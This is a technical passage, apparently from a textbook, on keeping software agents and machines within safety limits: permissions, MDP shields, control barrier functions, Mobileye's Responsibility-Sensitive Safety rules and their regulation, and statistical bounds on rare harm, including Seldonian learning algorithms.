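A software agent can delete records, leak secrets and spend money, even though it exerts no physical force. Designers usually limit it with a set of permissions. They usually choose these by the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task requires.

Suppose an agent copies figures from a company's invoices into a spreadsheet. It only needs to read one folder and write to one file, so its owner withholds permission to delete anything, send email or make payments. If the agent then tries to delete the invoices, because of a bug or because someone has hidden an instruction in one of them, the operating system blocks the command. It only compares the request with a list of the agent's permissions, so it doesn't have to predict what the command would do, as Weld and Etzioni's planner does.

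The check works however the agent reached its decision, but it has several weak points.

- Permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read private files and also send email can leak the files.
- Some permissions include many others. An agent that may run any script can do whatever a script can do.
- As with small risks spread over many insulin doses, a cap on single actions does not cap the total. An agent limited to £50 per purchase also needs a cap per day or per task.
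- An agent that can edit its own permissions effectively has no ceiling.
- The agent can misuse the permissions it needs. The invoice agent can still enter the wrong figures.

Owners can reduce these risks by granting permissions that expire when the task ends, keeping backups that the agent cannot reach, and requiring a person to approve anything irreversible. Approval adds less protection than it seems to if the person gets hundreds of requests a day and approves all of them.

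### Safe sets and shields

Whether an action is dangerous often depends on the situation. A cleaning robot can safely drive at full speed in the middle of a hall, but not at the top of the stairs. Checking that the robot has not yet fallen isn't enough, because a machine can satisfy a constraint now and already be unable to avoid breaking it later (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*). A runtime filter therefore has to keep the machine inside a safe set, which is a set of situations the machine can always stay within by choosing suitable actions.

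A shield does this for a world model made of separate states and actions. Suppose the cleaning robot moves across a tiled floor towards some stairs. Its state consists of the number of tiles left before the edge and its speed, from 0 to 3 tiles per step. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, keep it or lower it by 1. It then moves the number of tiles given by its new speed. Engineers compute the shield as follows.

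1. Mark the bad states. Here, these are all the states in which the robot has gone over the edge.
2. Mark every state in which all the available actions lead to a marked state. At speed 3 with one tile left, even braking carries the robot 2 tiles, so this state is marked.
3. Repeat until a round adds nothing new. At speed 3 with two tiles left, braking takes the robot to the last tile at speed 2, a state that the previous round marked. This state is therefore marked too.
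4. The unmarked states form the safe set. While the robot runs, block any action that leads out of it.

In this example, the robot needs at least three tiles in front of it at speed 3 and at least one at speed 2. If it is moving at speed 2 with four tiles left and its program selects speeding up, the robot would end the step at speed 3 with one tile left. The shield blocks this action because it would lead unavoidably to a fall two steps later. With six tiles left, the shield would allow it.

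When an action's result depends partly on chance, a zero-harm shield marks a state if every action available there could lead to a marked state. To calculate this, engineers need to know which outcomes are possible. If the limit is on the probability of harm, they also need to know how likely each outcome is.

### Why a limit on probability is harder to enforce

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) considers two properties a shield should have. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of states, actions and probabilities.) A shield is safe if it keeps the machine within the limit whatever program is choosing the actions. It is permissive if it never interferes with a program that would have stayed within the limit anyway.

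If the limit is zero harm and the machine starts in the safe set, the ordinary shield is both safe and permissive. It is safe because the machine never leaves the safe set. It is permissive because it blocks only actions with some chance of leading to a state where harm can no longer be ruled out, and a program that never does harm would not take those actions.

Heck and colleagues prove that this fails if the limit is "harm with probability at most p", for any p between 0 and 1. For example, suppose p is 0.5 and a delivery robot is equally likely to be sent down corridor A or corridor B. Each corridor has a safe, slow route and a shortcut that is certain to injure someone, so there are four simple programs.

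| Program | In corridor A | In corridor B | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | slow route | slow route | 0 |
| Risky in A | shortcut | slow route | 0.5 |
| Risky in B | slow route | shortcut | 0.5 |
| Reckless | shortcut | shortcut | 1 |

Every program except Reckless is within the limit. If the robot is in corridor A and its program proposes the shortcut, the program could be Risky in A or Reckless. The shield cannot distinguish them, because they differ only in what they would have done in corridor B. A permissive shield must allow the shortcut, since otherwise it would interfere with Risky in A. By the same reasoning, it must allow the shortcut in corridor B, so it never interferes with Reckless, which is certain to injure someone.

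According to the theorem, for every such p there is a five-state model in which no shield is both safe and permissive. In other models a shield may be both. The theorem also applies only to shields that must work with any program and can use only what has happened so far and the action now proposed. If engineers could read the whole program in advance, they could add up its risks on both branches and reject only Reckless. But shields are most useful for programs too complicated to check this way.

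Designers therefore have to give something up, and Heck and colleagues describe three ways to do so.

- An optimistic shield assumes that the program would have acted as safely as possible on the branches it did not take. It allows both shortcuts, so it is permissive but not safe.
- A pessimistic shield assumes the program would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It blocks both shortcuts, so it is safe but interferes with two acceptable programs.
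- A saturated shield settles in advance how to divide the permitted risk. It might allow the shortcut in A and block it in B. It is safe, and it could not allow any further program without becoming unsafe.

The mathematics does not determine which saturated shield to use. If different people live along the two corridors, choosing one means deciding who bears the risk.

A limit on total risk also requires the shield to keep a record of what has happened. In another example from the paper, a machine takes three steps. It can choose a 10% risk of harm or no risk at each of the first two steps, and faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the third. Taking one optional risk brings the total to 19%, and taking both brings it to 27.1%. If the limit is 20%, the shield should allow the second risk only if the machine did not take the first. An older kind of shield blocks an action if its risk is too far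 above that of the safest action at that step. This comparison gives the same result at both of the first two steps, so the older shield must allow both optional risks or neither.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings, including a slippery corridor with a pit and drone deliveries around obstacles. In the corridor, a program trained to ignore safety reached the pit 12.5% of the time. This was already within a limit of 20%, but the zero-harm shield allowed only 2% of the program's actions. A shield built from records of the program's behaviour, which approximates a saturated one, allowed 97%. With a limit of 10%, the shield built from records allowed 20% of actions and kept the risk at exactly 10%. In a battery-management task, a version of the older, step-by-step shield blocked nothing, so the probability of failure was 48% even when the limit was 1%.

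The new shields need a lot of recorded behaviour and a complete, correct model. They also must not adapt too quickly. If a shield added a newly proposed action to the permitted list as soon as a calculation showed that the enlarged list was safe, it would again fail to stop Reckless in the two corridors, because it would allow the shortcut in whichever corridor the robot entered. The version that learns during use therefore blocks a risky action the first time and allows it on the next run at the earliest.

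### Control barrier functions

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so engineers must divide them into a grid before computing a safe set by working backwards. With 100 values for each quantity, a machine described by two quantities has 10,000 states, and one described by six has a trillion. For machines like these, engineers often use a control barrier function, a formula that measures the remaining safety margin and limits how fast it may shrink.

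Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at speed v, at a distance d from it, and can brake at up to a metres per second squared. It needs a distance of v² ÷ 2a to stop, so its margin is

h = d − v²/(2a)

The safe set is every situation in which h, the robot's margin, is zero or more. The filter requires that h fall no faster than αh, where α is a number the designer chooses. The margin can therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero.

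To turn this into a limit on the robot's commands, let b be its braking. The distance d shrinks at rate v, and the stopping distance shrinks at rate vb/a, so h changes at a rate of −v + vb/a. The condition is then

−v + vb/a ≥ −αh, or b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

With d = 10 metres, v = 5 metres per second, a = 2 and α = 1, the margin is 10 − 25/4 = 3.75 metres. The robot must brake at 2 × (1 − 3.75/5) = 0.5 metres per second squared or more. If its program commands harder braking, the filter passes the command on unchanged. If the program commands the robot to speed up, the filter replaces the command with the nearest permitted one, braking at 0.5 metres per second squared.

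α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α = 0.5, the robot would have to brake at 1.25 metres per second squared, while with α = 2 it could still accelerate at 1. At the boundary, where h is zero, it must brake at the full 2 whatever α is. Inside the safe set, the formula never requires harder braking than that, so a robot whose brakes work as described can always comply.

Engineers at Bosch built a filter with a similar setting for machines that make decisions at fixed intervals. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) limit the share of the margin that the machine may lose in each step. If the share is 100%, the filter acts only at the boundary, often abruptly. A smaller share makes it act earlier and more gently. In a test on an electric motor that needs a new command every 150 millionths of a second,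 the filter took at most 28.04 millionths. The method also guides the machine back if something pushes it slightly outside the safe set. It applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, with constraints of a fairly simple shape.

For more complicated machines, a suitable formula for h can be hard to find. Schoellig and colleagues describe an alternative, the predictive safety filter. Before allowing a command, the filter checks whether the machine could afterwards follow some plan that breaks no constraint and ends somewhere known to be safe. For the robot near the wall, the plan could be to brake to a standstill. Designers then only have to find a small safe set in advance, but the machine has to plan at every step, which takes more computing power.

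### How filters fail

The guarantee for the robot near the wall assumes that it can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Suppose worn brakes deliver only 1.5. At 5 metres per second, the filter works as designed: it lets the robot come within 6.25 metres of the wall before h reaches zero, and then applies full braking. But the robot now needs 25 ÷ 3 = 8.33 metres to stop, about 2 metres more than it has, so it hits the wall at 2.5 metres per second.

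A filter can also cause trouble when its barrier is correct. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, show that it can keep one quantity within its limit while another grows without bound. In their simplest example, the state of a machine consists of three numbers. The control input directly changes x₂, which is the rate of change of x₁, and x₃ changes at the rate

3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃

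where a is now a property of the machine, not its braking. The constraint is that x₁ must never be negative. To ensure this, the filter also keeps 2x₁ + x₂ from becoming negative, which prevents x₁ from falling too fast. Adding the two conditions gives 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. If a = 1, then x₃ changes at a rate of at least x₃. Once it is positive, it must keep growing exponentially, and no permitted command can bring it down. If a = −1, x₃ has a natural tendency to shrink, and the machine settles.

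In the simulation, the controller without the filter brought all three numbers to rest in both cases and never made x₁ negative, but it lowered x₁ faster than the filter allowed. With a = 1, the filter therefore prevented no violation and made x₃ grow without limit.

They found a similar problem with a simulated cart balancing a pole. The filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright, but the cart drifted steadily away. A real cart could roll into someone while its filter detected no violation. Choi and colleagues give conditions under which the rest of the machine's state stays bounded, which they call minimum-phase conditions after a similar idea in control theory. The cart met these conditions only with a controller that also steadied the cart and a setting that let the filter act late enough. With a more cautious setting, the cart still drifted, so making a filter more cautious about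 one harm can make another worse.

Filters may also stop a machine from finishing its task. If a robot's target is directly behind a pillar, the filter may cancel every move forward while the program keeps sending the same command, and the robot stays where it is. This is harmless if the robot is a vacuum cleaner but could be dangerous if it is delivering a defibrillator.

Standard barrier filters assume the margin is known everywhere, but a real robot detects an obstacle only when it comes within sensor range. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) addresses this with a filter that phases in the constraint gradually as the margin shrinks, which also avoids sudden changes in the robot's motion. The paper proves that the robot stays safe, but the proof assumes no limit on how strongly it can brake or steer. If the robot near the wall has a sensor range of 5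 metres and is moving at 5 metres per second, it will detect the wall too late, because it needs 6.25 metres to stop, and will hit it at about 2.2 metres per second. To be safe, it must stay below √(2 × 2 × 5) ≈ 4.5 metres per second wherever its sensors show nothing ahead, and slower still if it takes time to react.

### Allowing for errors in the model

The simplest way to allow for a faulty model is to assume the worst. If the designers of the wall robot use 1.5 instead of 2 for its braking in the formula, it will stop in time even with worn brakes. At 10 metres from the wall and 5 metres per second, it must brake at 1.0 instead of 0.5. Its highest permitted speed at that distance falls by 13%, from 6.3 to 5.5 metres per second, even when the brakes work perfectly.

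More recent methods are designed to reduce this drawback by adjusting the allowance while the machine runs. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) applies the filter to an idealized model of the machine whose behaviour is known exactly. A separate controller makes the real machine follow the model and adjusts itself based on the errors. The filter adds a safety allowance that shrinks as the real machine follows the model more closely.

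Researchers compared several filters on a simulated drone that had to fly round a spherical obstacle. The drone's motion and motor strength differed from what the designers had assumed.

| Filter | Avoided the obstacle? | Flight path |
|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier filter | no | |
| Filter on the idealized model, without an allowance | no | |
| Two filters that adapt to the real drone | yes | oscillating |
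| Filter on the idealized model, with an allowance | yes | smoother |

The adaptive filters oscillated because the controller was adjusting the drone's commands to follow the route while the filter was adjusting them to avoid the obstacle. Autenrieb and colleagues do not report how much time or energy each method used, so the comparison does not show how much more of either the extra safety required. Their proof requires known limits on how wrong the model can be. Part of the allowance depends only on those limits, so it remains even when the drone follows the model perfectly.

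Designers can instead accept a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability or only on average. A common version in machine learning, described by Schoellig and colleagues, limits the expected total safety cost over the whole run. This permits occasional serious violations if the average is low enough.

A filter also needs a rule for when no available command satisfies its constraint. One solution is a soft constraint, which the machine can break, but with a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. If the penalty is large enough and the problem has a suitable mathematical form, the machine will break the constraint only when no command satisfies it. The robot with worn brakes, 6.25 metres from the wall, cannot brake at the required 2 metres per second squared. If the constraint is hard, the filter finds no permitted command and may return an error, whereas a soft constraint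 lets the robot brake as hard as it can, at 1.5 metres per second squared, so that it hits the wall as slowly as possible.

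## Never at fault: a rule for automated cars

A car in traffic cannot avoid every crash, because other cars may box it in and hit it whatever it does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, therefore aimed to guarantee only that the car would never cause a crash. Their 2017 model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when doing things that could harm others, into formulas that a program can check. They wanted such formulas partly because they thought test mileage alone could not show that a car was safe.

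RSS formalizes five rules.

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something other drivers give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Under the third rule, a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to stop.

### The safe following distance

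The first rule requires a definition of a safe gap. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard without warning. The rear car takes some time to respond, may be speeding up during that time, and then brakes less hard than the front car. The gap is safe if the rear car would still stop without a collision. The shortest safe gap is

d = max{0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)}

where

- v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars
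- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a is the most it may accelerate during that time
- b is the least it will brake afterwards
- B is the most the front car is expected to brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 21 metres while responding and reaches 22 metres per second. It then covers another 60.5 metres while braking. The front car covers 25 metres while braking, so the safe gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

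RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way. Two cars are in danger if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so cars travelling side by side in separate lanes are in no danger until one drifts towards the other. The car must then make a "proper response", which depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If it was the sideways distance, both cars must stop moving towards each other. If it was the gap between a front and a rear car, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

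Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule will never hit the car in front. The proof for a single lane in which nobody reverses has four steps.

1. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe.
2. While the gap remains safe there is no collision, because the gap must become unsafe before it can close.
3. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision, even if the front car brakes at B. The formula defines it that way.
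4. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe. In both cases the argument starts again from an earlier step, so it covers the whole journey.

When many cars are nearby, the program calculates the proper response to each one and applies the strictest. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up to avoid being hit from behind. If it did, a car might have to accelerate to avoid the car behind and brake to avoid the car in front at the same time.

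*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a different planning method with the same aim. It calculates the areas other road users could reach, excluding any behaviour that would make those users solely responsible for a crash.

### Choosing the numbers

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. In the example, a front car that brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8 stops in 20 metres instead of 25. The rear car then has 76.5 metres to stop. If it was speeding up while it responded, as the rule allows, it needs 81.5 metres and hits the front car at 6.3 metres per second. If it had kept a steady speed, it would have needed only 70 metres and stopped in time.

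Designers could rule out this crash by assuming that the front car can stop instantly. The last term of the formula then disappears, and the gap grows to 81.5 metres, or about four seconds of driving. The table shows the gap at 20 metres per second for different choices of numbers, and how many 4.5-metre cars a lane could carry per hour if they all kept exactly that gap.

| Response time (s) | Own braking (m/s²) | Assumed front braking (m/s²) | Gap (m) | Cars per hour |
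|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 56.5 | 1,180 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 61.5 | 1,090 |
| 1 | 4 | unlimited | 81.5 | 840 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 22.0 | 2,720 |

A higher value of B makes the guarantee hold in more cases, but it makes the car drive more cautiously and the road less useful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other. They could differ for automated cars, which usually respond faster than people, and for wet or icy roads.

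B also limits the front car, which should never brake harder than B. This limit protects the car behind but may endanger someone ahead. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would hit a child 22 metres away if it braked at 8 metres per second squared, but would stop in time if it braked at 10. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, warn that too strict a limit on braking would increase other kinds of crash.

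### When the physics is different

Koopman and colleagues did their review with funding from Intel, Mobileye's parent company. They confirmed the formula for common situations but found that it has an error when the rear car has better brakes. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss an earlier collision.

For example, if the brakes in the earlier case are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at 4, the formula gives a safe gap of 1.25 metres. But during the one-second response time the rear car covers 21 metres and the front car 18, so they collide before the rear car starts to brake. The gap needs to be 7.5 metres. The original proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for it.

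The other problem they describe is harder to correct, because a car's braking depends on its tyres, the slope, the bend and the road surface under each wheel, and the program doesn't have exact values for any of these. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, they calculate safe gaps ranging from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has excellent brakes and the front car poor ones, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car is not. A car that always kept the 727-metre gap would be of little use on a dry road.

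They suggest dividing the operating domain into many small parts, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and proving the car safe in each. The car then has to work out which part it is in. On a good road it might need a gap of 40 metres, but if it has failed to notice ice, it might need nearly 700. The proof for the good road would still be correct, but it wouldn't apply to the icy road the car is on.

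Some events violate the assumptions. A boulder may fall onto the road and stop the front car faster than any brakes could, or the front car may slide backwards down an icy hill. RSS also covers only the car's decisions, so it assumes that the sensors, software and brakes work. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, adds that each rule and its proof apply to one kind of scenario, such as a car cutting in or two cars meeting at a crossing. Someone therefore has to check that the list of scenarios is complete.

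### If everyone complied

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that if every road user followed RSS, there would be no collisions, a result they call "utopia". For road users who can see each other, this follows from the earlier argument, because a collision requires a dangerous situation and the two parties' proper responses are enough to end it safely.

Hidden road users make the proof harder. RSS lets a driver assume that nobody out of sight is moving unreasonably fast or has already broken the rules. If a third car hides two others from each other but is responding properly to both, each can rely on the third car, and the two will behave as if they could see each other. The written proof covers only people hidden by another road user, although the same paper discusses junctions where a building blocks the view.

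The result is a useful test of the rules, because it means that obeying them will not cause drivers to crash into each other. It would hold on real roads only if everyone complied, including pedestrians, and nobody's brakes or eyesight failed, so it is not a forecast. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up by the same researchers, makes the more cautious claim that crashes resulting from driving decisions would become rare. It also proposes that human-driven cars brake gently by themselves when RSS requires it, which would bring more traffic under the rules.

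### Blameless crashes

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if they did not make the proper response. A car that always makes the proper response is never responsible, but it may still injure people whom a more careful car would have spared.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe one such crash. A car is following another at the safe distance when the front car suddenly swerves around a stationary one. The follower has traffic beside it, so it cannot swerve and hits the stationary car. In their worked example, the follower sees the stationary car from about 56.5 metres away and may need 81.5 metres to stop, so it could hit the car at 50 kilometres an hour. Under RSS, the follower is not responsible, because it may assume that the front car was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The front car broke the rules, but it was not in the crash, and the researchers are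 unsure whether anyone can blame it either.

A gap of 81.5 metres would have prevented this crash. The researchers reject gaps that long because people do not drive that way on motorways. That may be a good reason, but it is a judgement about how much harm to accept in return for faster traffic. Designers of minimally harming machines have to make the same judgement. If a rule forbids fault instead of harm, its designers still make this judgement when they choose what drivers may assume.

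The assumptions about pedestrians raise the same difficulty. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, a car with a green light may pass at normal speed, and it is not responsible if the person steps out too late for it to stop. The car may also drive as if nobody will run out from behind a parked car. Under the model's definitions, a small child who did so would be responsible for the crash.

Koopman and colleagues agree that traffic would come to a halt if every car drove as if a child were about to run out from behind each parked car. They recommend adjusting the assumed likelihood to the circumstances. It could be low in the middle of the night, higher when children are nearby, and very high when a ball has just rolled into the street.

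The researchers' fifth rule addresses part of this objection. If another road user behaves improperly and the car can still avoid a crash, it must do so, even though the crash would not have been its fault. In Mobileye's example, an object suddenly appears in the car's path, and the car must swerve into the next lane, even across a line it would normally have to respect, unless this would cause a different collision. In the formal version, the car looks for a manoeuvre that would avoid the crash if the other road user carried on as they were. The manoeuvre must also respect the proper response to everyone else, so the car cannot save one person by endangering another.

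The rule still leaves out some harm that the car could prevent. It applies only once a situation is dangerous, so it does not require the car to slow down beforehand for a pedestrian who seems distracted. It also requires only manoeuvres that avoid the crash completely. Suppose a person steps out 10 metres in front of a car travelling at 14 metres per second, with no room to swerve. Braking at 8 metres per second squared would reduce the speed of impact to 6 metres per second, while braking at 4, the proper response, would reduce it only to 10.8. Neither prevents the collision, so the fifth rule does not apply, and the car would be blameless at either speed. Any sensible manufacturer would still make the car brake as hard as possible to reduce harm, though the rule does not require it.

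The rule also does not let the car exchange a serious crash for a trivial one. A program that minimized harm would scrape an empty parked car to avoid killing someone, but the fifth rule does not require this, because the scrape would be another crash.

Another objection is that a company could define fault to suit its own cars. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* replies that RSS never clears an automated car where human judgement would blame it. To support this, the company applied the model to 37 types of situation that precede about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes in the United States. The exercise is sensible, but Mobileye was judging its own model, and people may disagree about particular crashes. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS must distinguish assertive from aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a particular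 society accepts.

### Standards and law

Mobileye lists a 2019 standard from an industry alliance in China that is based on RSS, including the safe distance, the dangerous situation and the proper response. The international engineering body IEEE adopted only part of the idea. Its standard 2846, published in 2022, requires developers to consider a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users might reasonably do. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains that these assumptions cover how pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles move in some common scenarios. Developers may use them with RSS or another model.

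The standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and IEEE states that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion guide from 2024 describes ways to find suitable values for the assumptions. Regulators have therefore not set the values for everyone, though Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had hoped they would, and developers still make much of the choice.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Neither automatically binds every country. Each country decides whether to bring a global technical regulation into its own law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.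 Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

A draft of the global regulation stated that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", a promise much like Mobileye's. It also required the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected to both requirements in comments to the US regulator. It called the first unachievable because sensors can be blocked, other people are unpredictable and cars need time to stop, and it proposed a ban on unreasonable risk instead. The unpredictability of other people is a weak reason, since a crash that someone else causes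 would not break the rule. The point about blocked sensors is better, because a car that drives into something it failed to detect has caused the crash.

The two tests can give different results. A car that passes a distracted pedestrian at full speed on a green light may be blameless under RSS, even though a careful driver would have slowed down. Competent drivers occasionally cause crashes, so a car that caused equally few could pass a comparison with them and still break an absolute ban on causing crashes.

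The adopted rules keep the comparison with a human driver. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must support their case with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads. The Alliance objected that nobody has defined how to measure this test, and the answer so far is to let manufacturers propose a method. A British proposal of May 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026) would have them explain how they apply the test, for instance by comparing the car with a reference driver or by checking for particular behaviour. Related draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs favours no method, but it calls for manufacturers to choose appropriate data on human drivers. The choice matters because ordinary crash records include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and a car could be safer than that average without being as safe as a careful driver.

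## What data can show about rare harm

To show that an automated car is as safe as a careful driver, its manufacturer has to estimate how often it causes serious harm. No amount of test driving can show that the car will never cause such harm, because it could still do so in the next hour. Tests can support only a high-probability guarantee, meaning that a constraint holds except with a stated small probability. A program that learns its behaviour from data can likewise be given a high-probability guarantee, but not an absolute one.

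### Counting hours without an accident

Suppose a machine does harm with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n harmless trials one can be 95% confident that the risk per trial is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 harmless trials, the upper bound on the risk is 1 in 100.

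Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest the same figure for deaths caused by automated cars. They put the rate for human drivers at about one fatal accident in a million hours, and assume that people will accept machines only if they are a thousand times safer. The table applies the rule of three to both rates, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour.

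| Rate to rule out | Hours without a death | Miles | Time for 1,000 cars driving nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 90 million | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 90 billion | 340 years |

A single death during the longer test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that a test of 1/p trials is too short, where p is the chance of an accident in each trial. If p is below 0.1, such a test has a probability of at least e⁻², or 13.5%, of ending without an accident, and the car's record would then look the same as a perfect car's. This bound is loose, and for small p the probability is about 37%. A test three times as long lowers it to about 5%, in line with the rule of three.

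The rule also assumes that the test hours are a fair sample of the hours the machine will later work. A company could easily collect millions of miles on empty roads, but they would show little about how often its car would hit people on busy ones. Software used by many people can collect trials much faster. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would reach 3 billion in a month, but the count would be useful only if someone could tell which conversations had done harm.

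### Updates and shortcuts

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if someone changes a single line of the planning code after 30 billion miles of testing, the testing must start again, because the change may have introduced a new fault.

This is too strict for some changes. If engineers can show that a new line affects only the colour of the dashboard, the miles driven before the change still count as evidence. But the worry is justified for changes to driving decisions. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that kills someone once in a million hours. The expected rate after an update is then at least one death in 100 million hours, ten times the target, however well the previous version performed. To meet the target, the developer would have to be 99.9% sure that the update contained no such fault.

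Companies have looked for evidence that takes less time to collect. One option is to count how often a safety driver had to take over, since takeovers are much more common than crashes. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that near misses predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases that matter most. A car could also avoid takeovers by driving only in light traffic.

Engineers can also drive the billions of miles in a simulator. Even if they have checked that the simulator gives the right accident rate for one version of the program, a new version might very rarely do something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. If nobody has modelled how people react to that manoeuvre, the crash will never happen in the simulator. Simulations are therefore weak evidence that no faults remain, though they are still a cheap way to find them.

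Redundancy can reduce the amount of data needed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough to check their car's sensing, because separate systems detect each object. For example, if two systems each miss a dangerous object in one hour out of 32,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, it takes about 95,000 hours without a miss to show that one system's miss rate is no higher than one hour in 32,000. Engineers can also run new sensing software on old recordings, so an update does not require new driving.

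This method needs less data only if the two systems fail independently, which is hard to check. Fog or a low sun might blind both at once. If this happened once in ten million hours, the rate would be 100 times the target, and 100,000 hours of recordings would have a 1% chance of including an example.

### Learning under a limit

A program that learns from data could test its own behaviour before anyone uses it. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to build this test into the learning algorithm. *Science* published a later version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, in 2019.

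The user defines a function g that is greater than zero when a solution, such as a dosing rule, behaves unacceptably. The user also chooses a small probability δ. The algorithm must satisfy

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Asimov's *Foundation* who forecasts the future of societies with statistics.

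The probability in this formula is over the data the algorithm happens to receive. Suppose g is positive when a dosing rule harms more than 1 patient in 1,000, and δ is 5%. The algorithm then has at most a 5% chance of returning a rule that exceeds this limit. If it does, everyone treated with that rule faces the higher risk. If 20 hospitals each ran the algorithm on their own data, the chance that at least one of them got such a rule could be as high as 64%.

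The algorithm for predicting a number, such as a grade, has three steps.

1. It sets aside 80% of the data for a safety test.
2. With the other 20%, it looks for the solution that does best at the main task among those it expects to pass the test. This solution is the candidate.
3. It uses the test data to calculate an upper limit on g for the candidate, with confidence 1 − δ. If the limit is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

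The two sets of data must be separate. If the algorithm tried 1,000 slightly unsafe solutions on the same data, and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 50 would pass.

For the upper limit, the strict version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity with a known range b. The limit on the average is

average in the test data + b√(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

where m is the number of test cases. For harm that either happens or does not, b is 1. After 1,000 harmless cases and with δ at 5%, this gives a limit of 3.9%, while the rule of three gives 0.3%. Hoeffding's inequality is therefore a wasteful way to bound rare harm. To get the limit down to 0.1%, it needs about 1.5 million harmless cases, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three.

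Thomas and colleagues also offer a version based on Student's t-test, which assumes that averages roughly follow a bell curve. They call it quasi-Seldonian because its guarantee is only approximate. In an invented hiring example, the strict version needed data on about 500,000 past applicants to return a solution more than half the time, while the approximate version needed about 1,500. In 2,000 runs at each sample size, each with new data, the approximate version kept its failure rate below the chosen 5%.

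However, the t-test is dangerous when harm is rare. It estimates uncertainty from the spread of the test data, and if no harm occurs in the test there is no spread, so the upper limit on the harm rate is zero. Suppose a solution harms 1% of people and the test has 100 cases. There is a 37% chance that nobody in the test is harmed, and the solution then passes even if the user asked for a harm rate below 1 in 1,000. The approximate version is better suited to behaviour that shows up in ordinary samples, as it did in both main experiments.

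### Student grades and insulin

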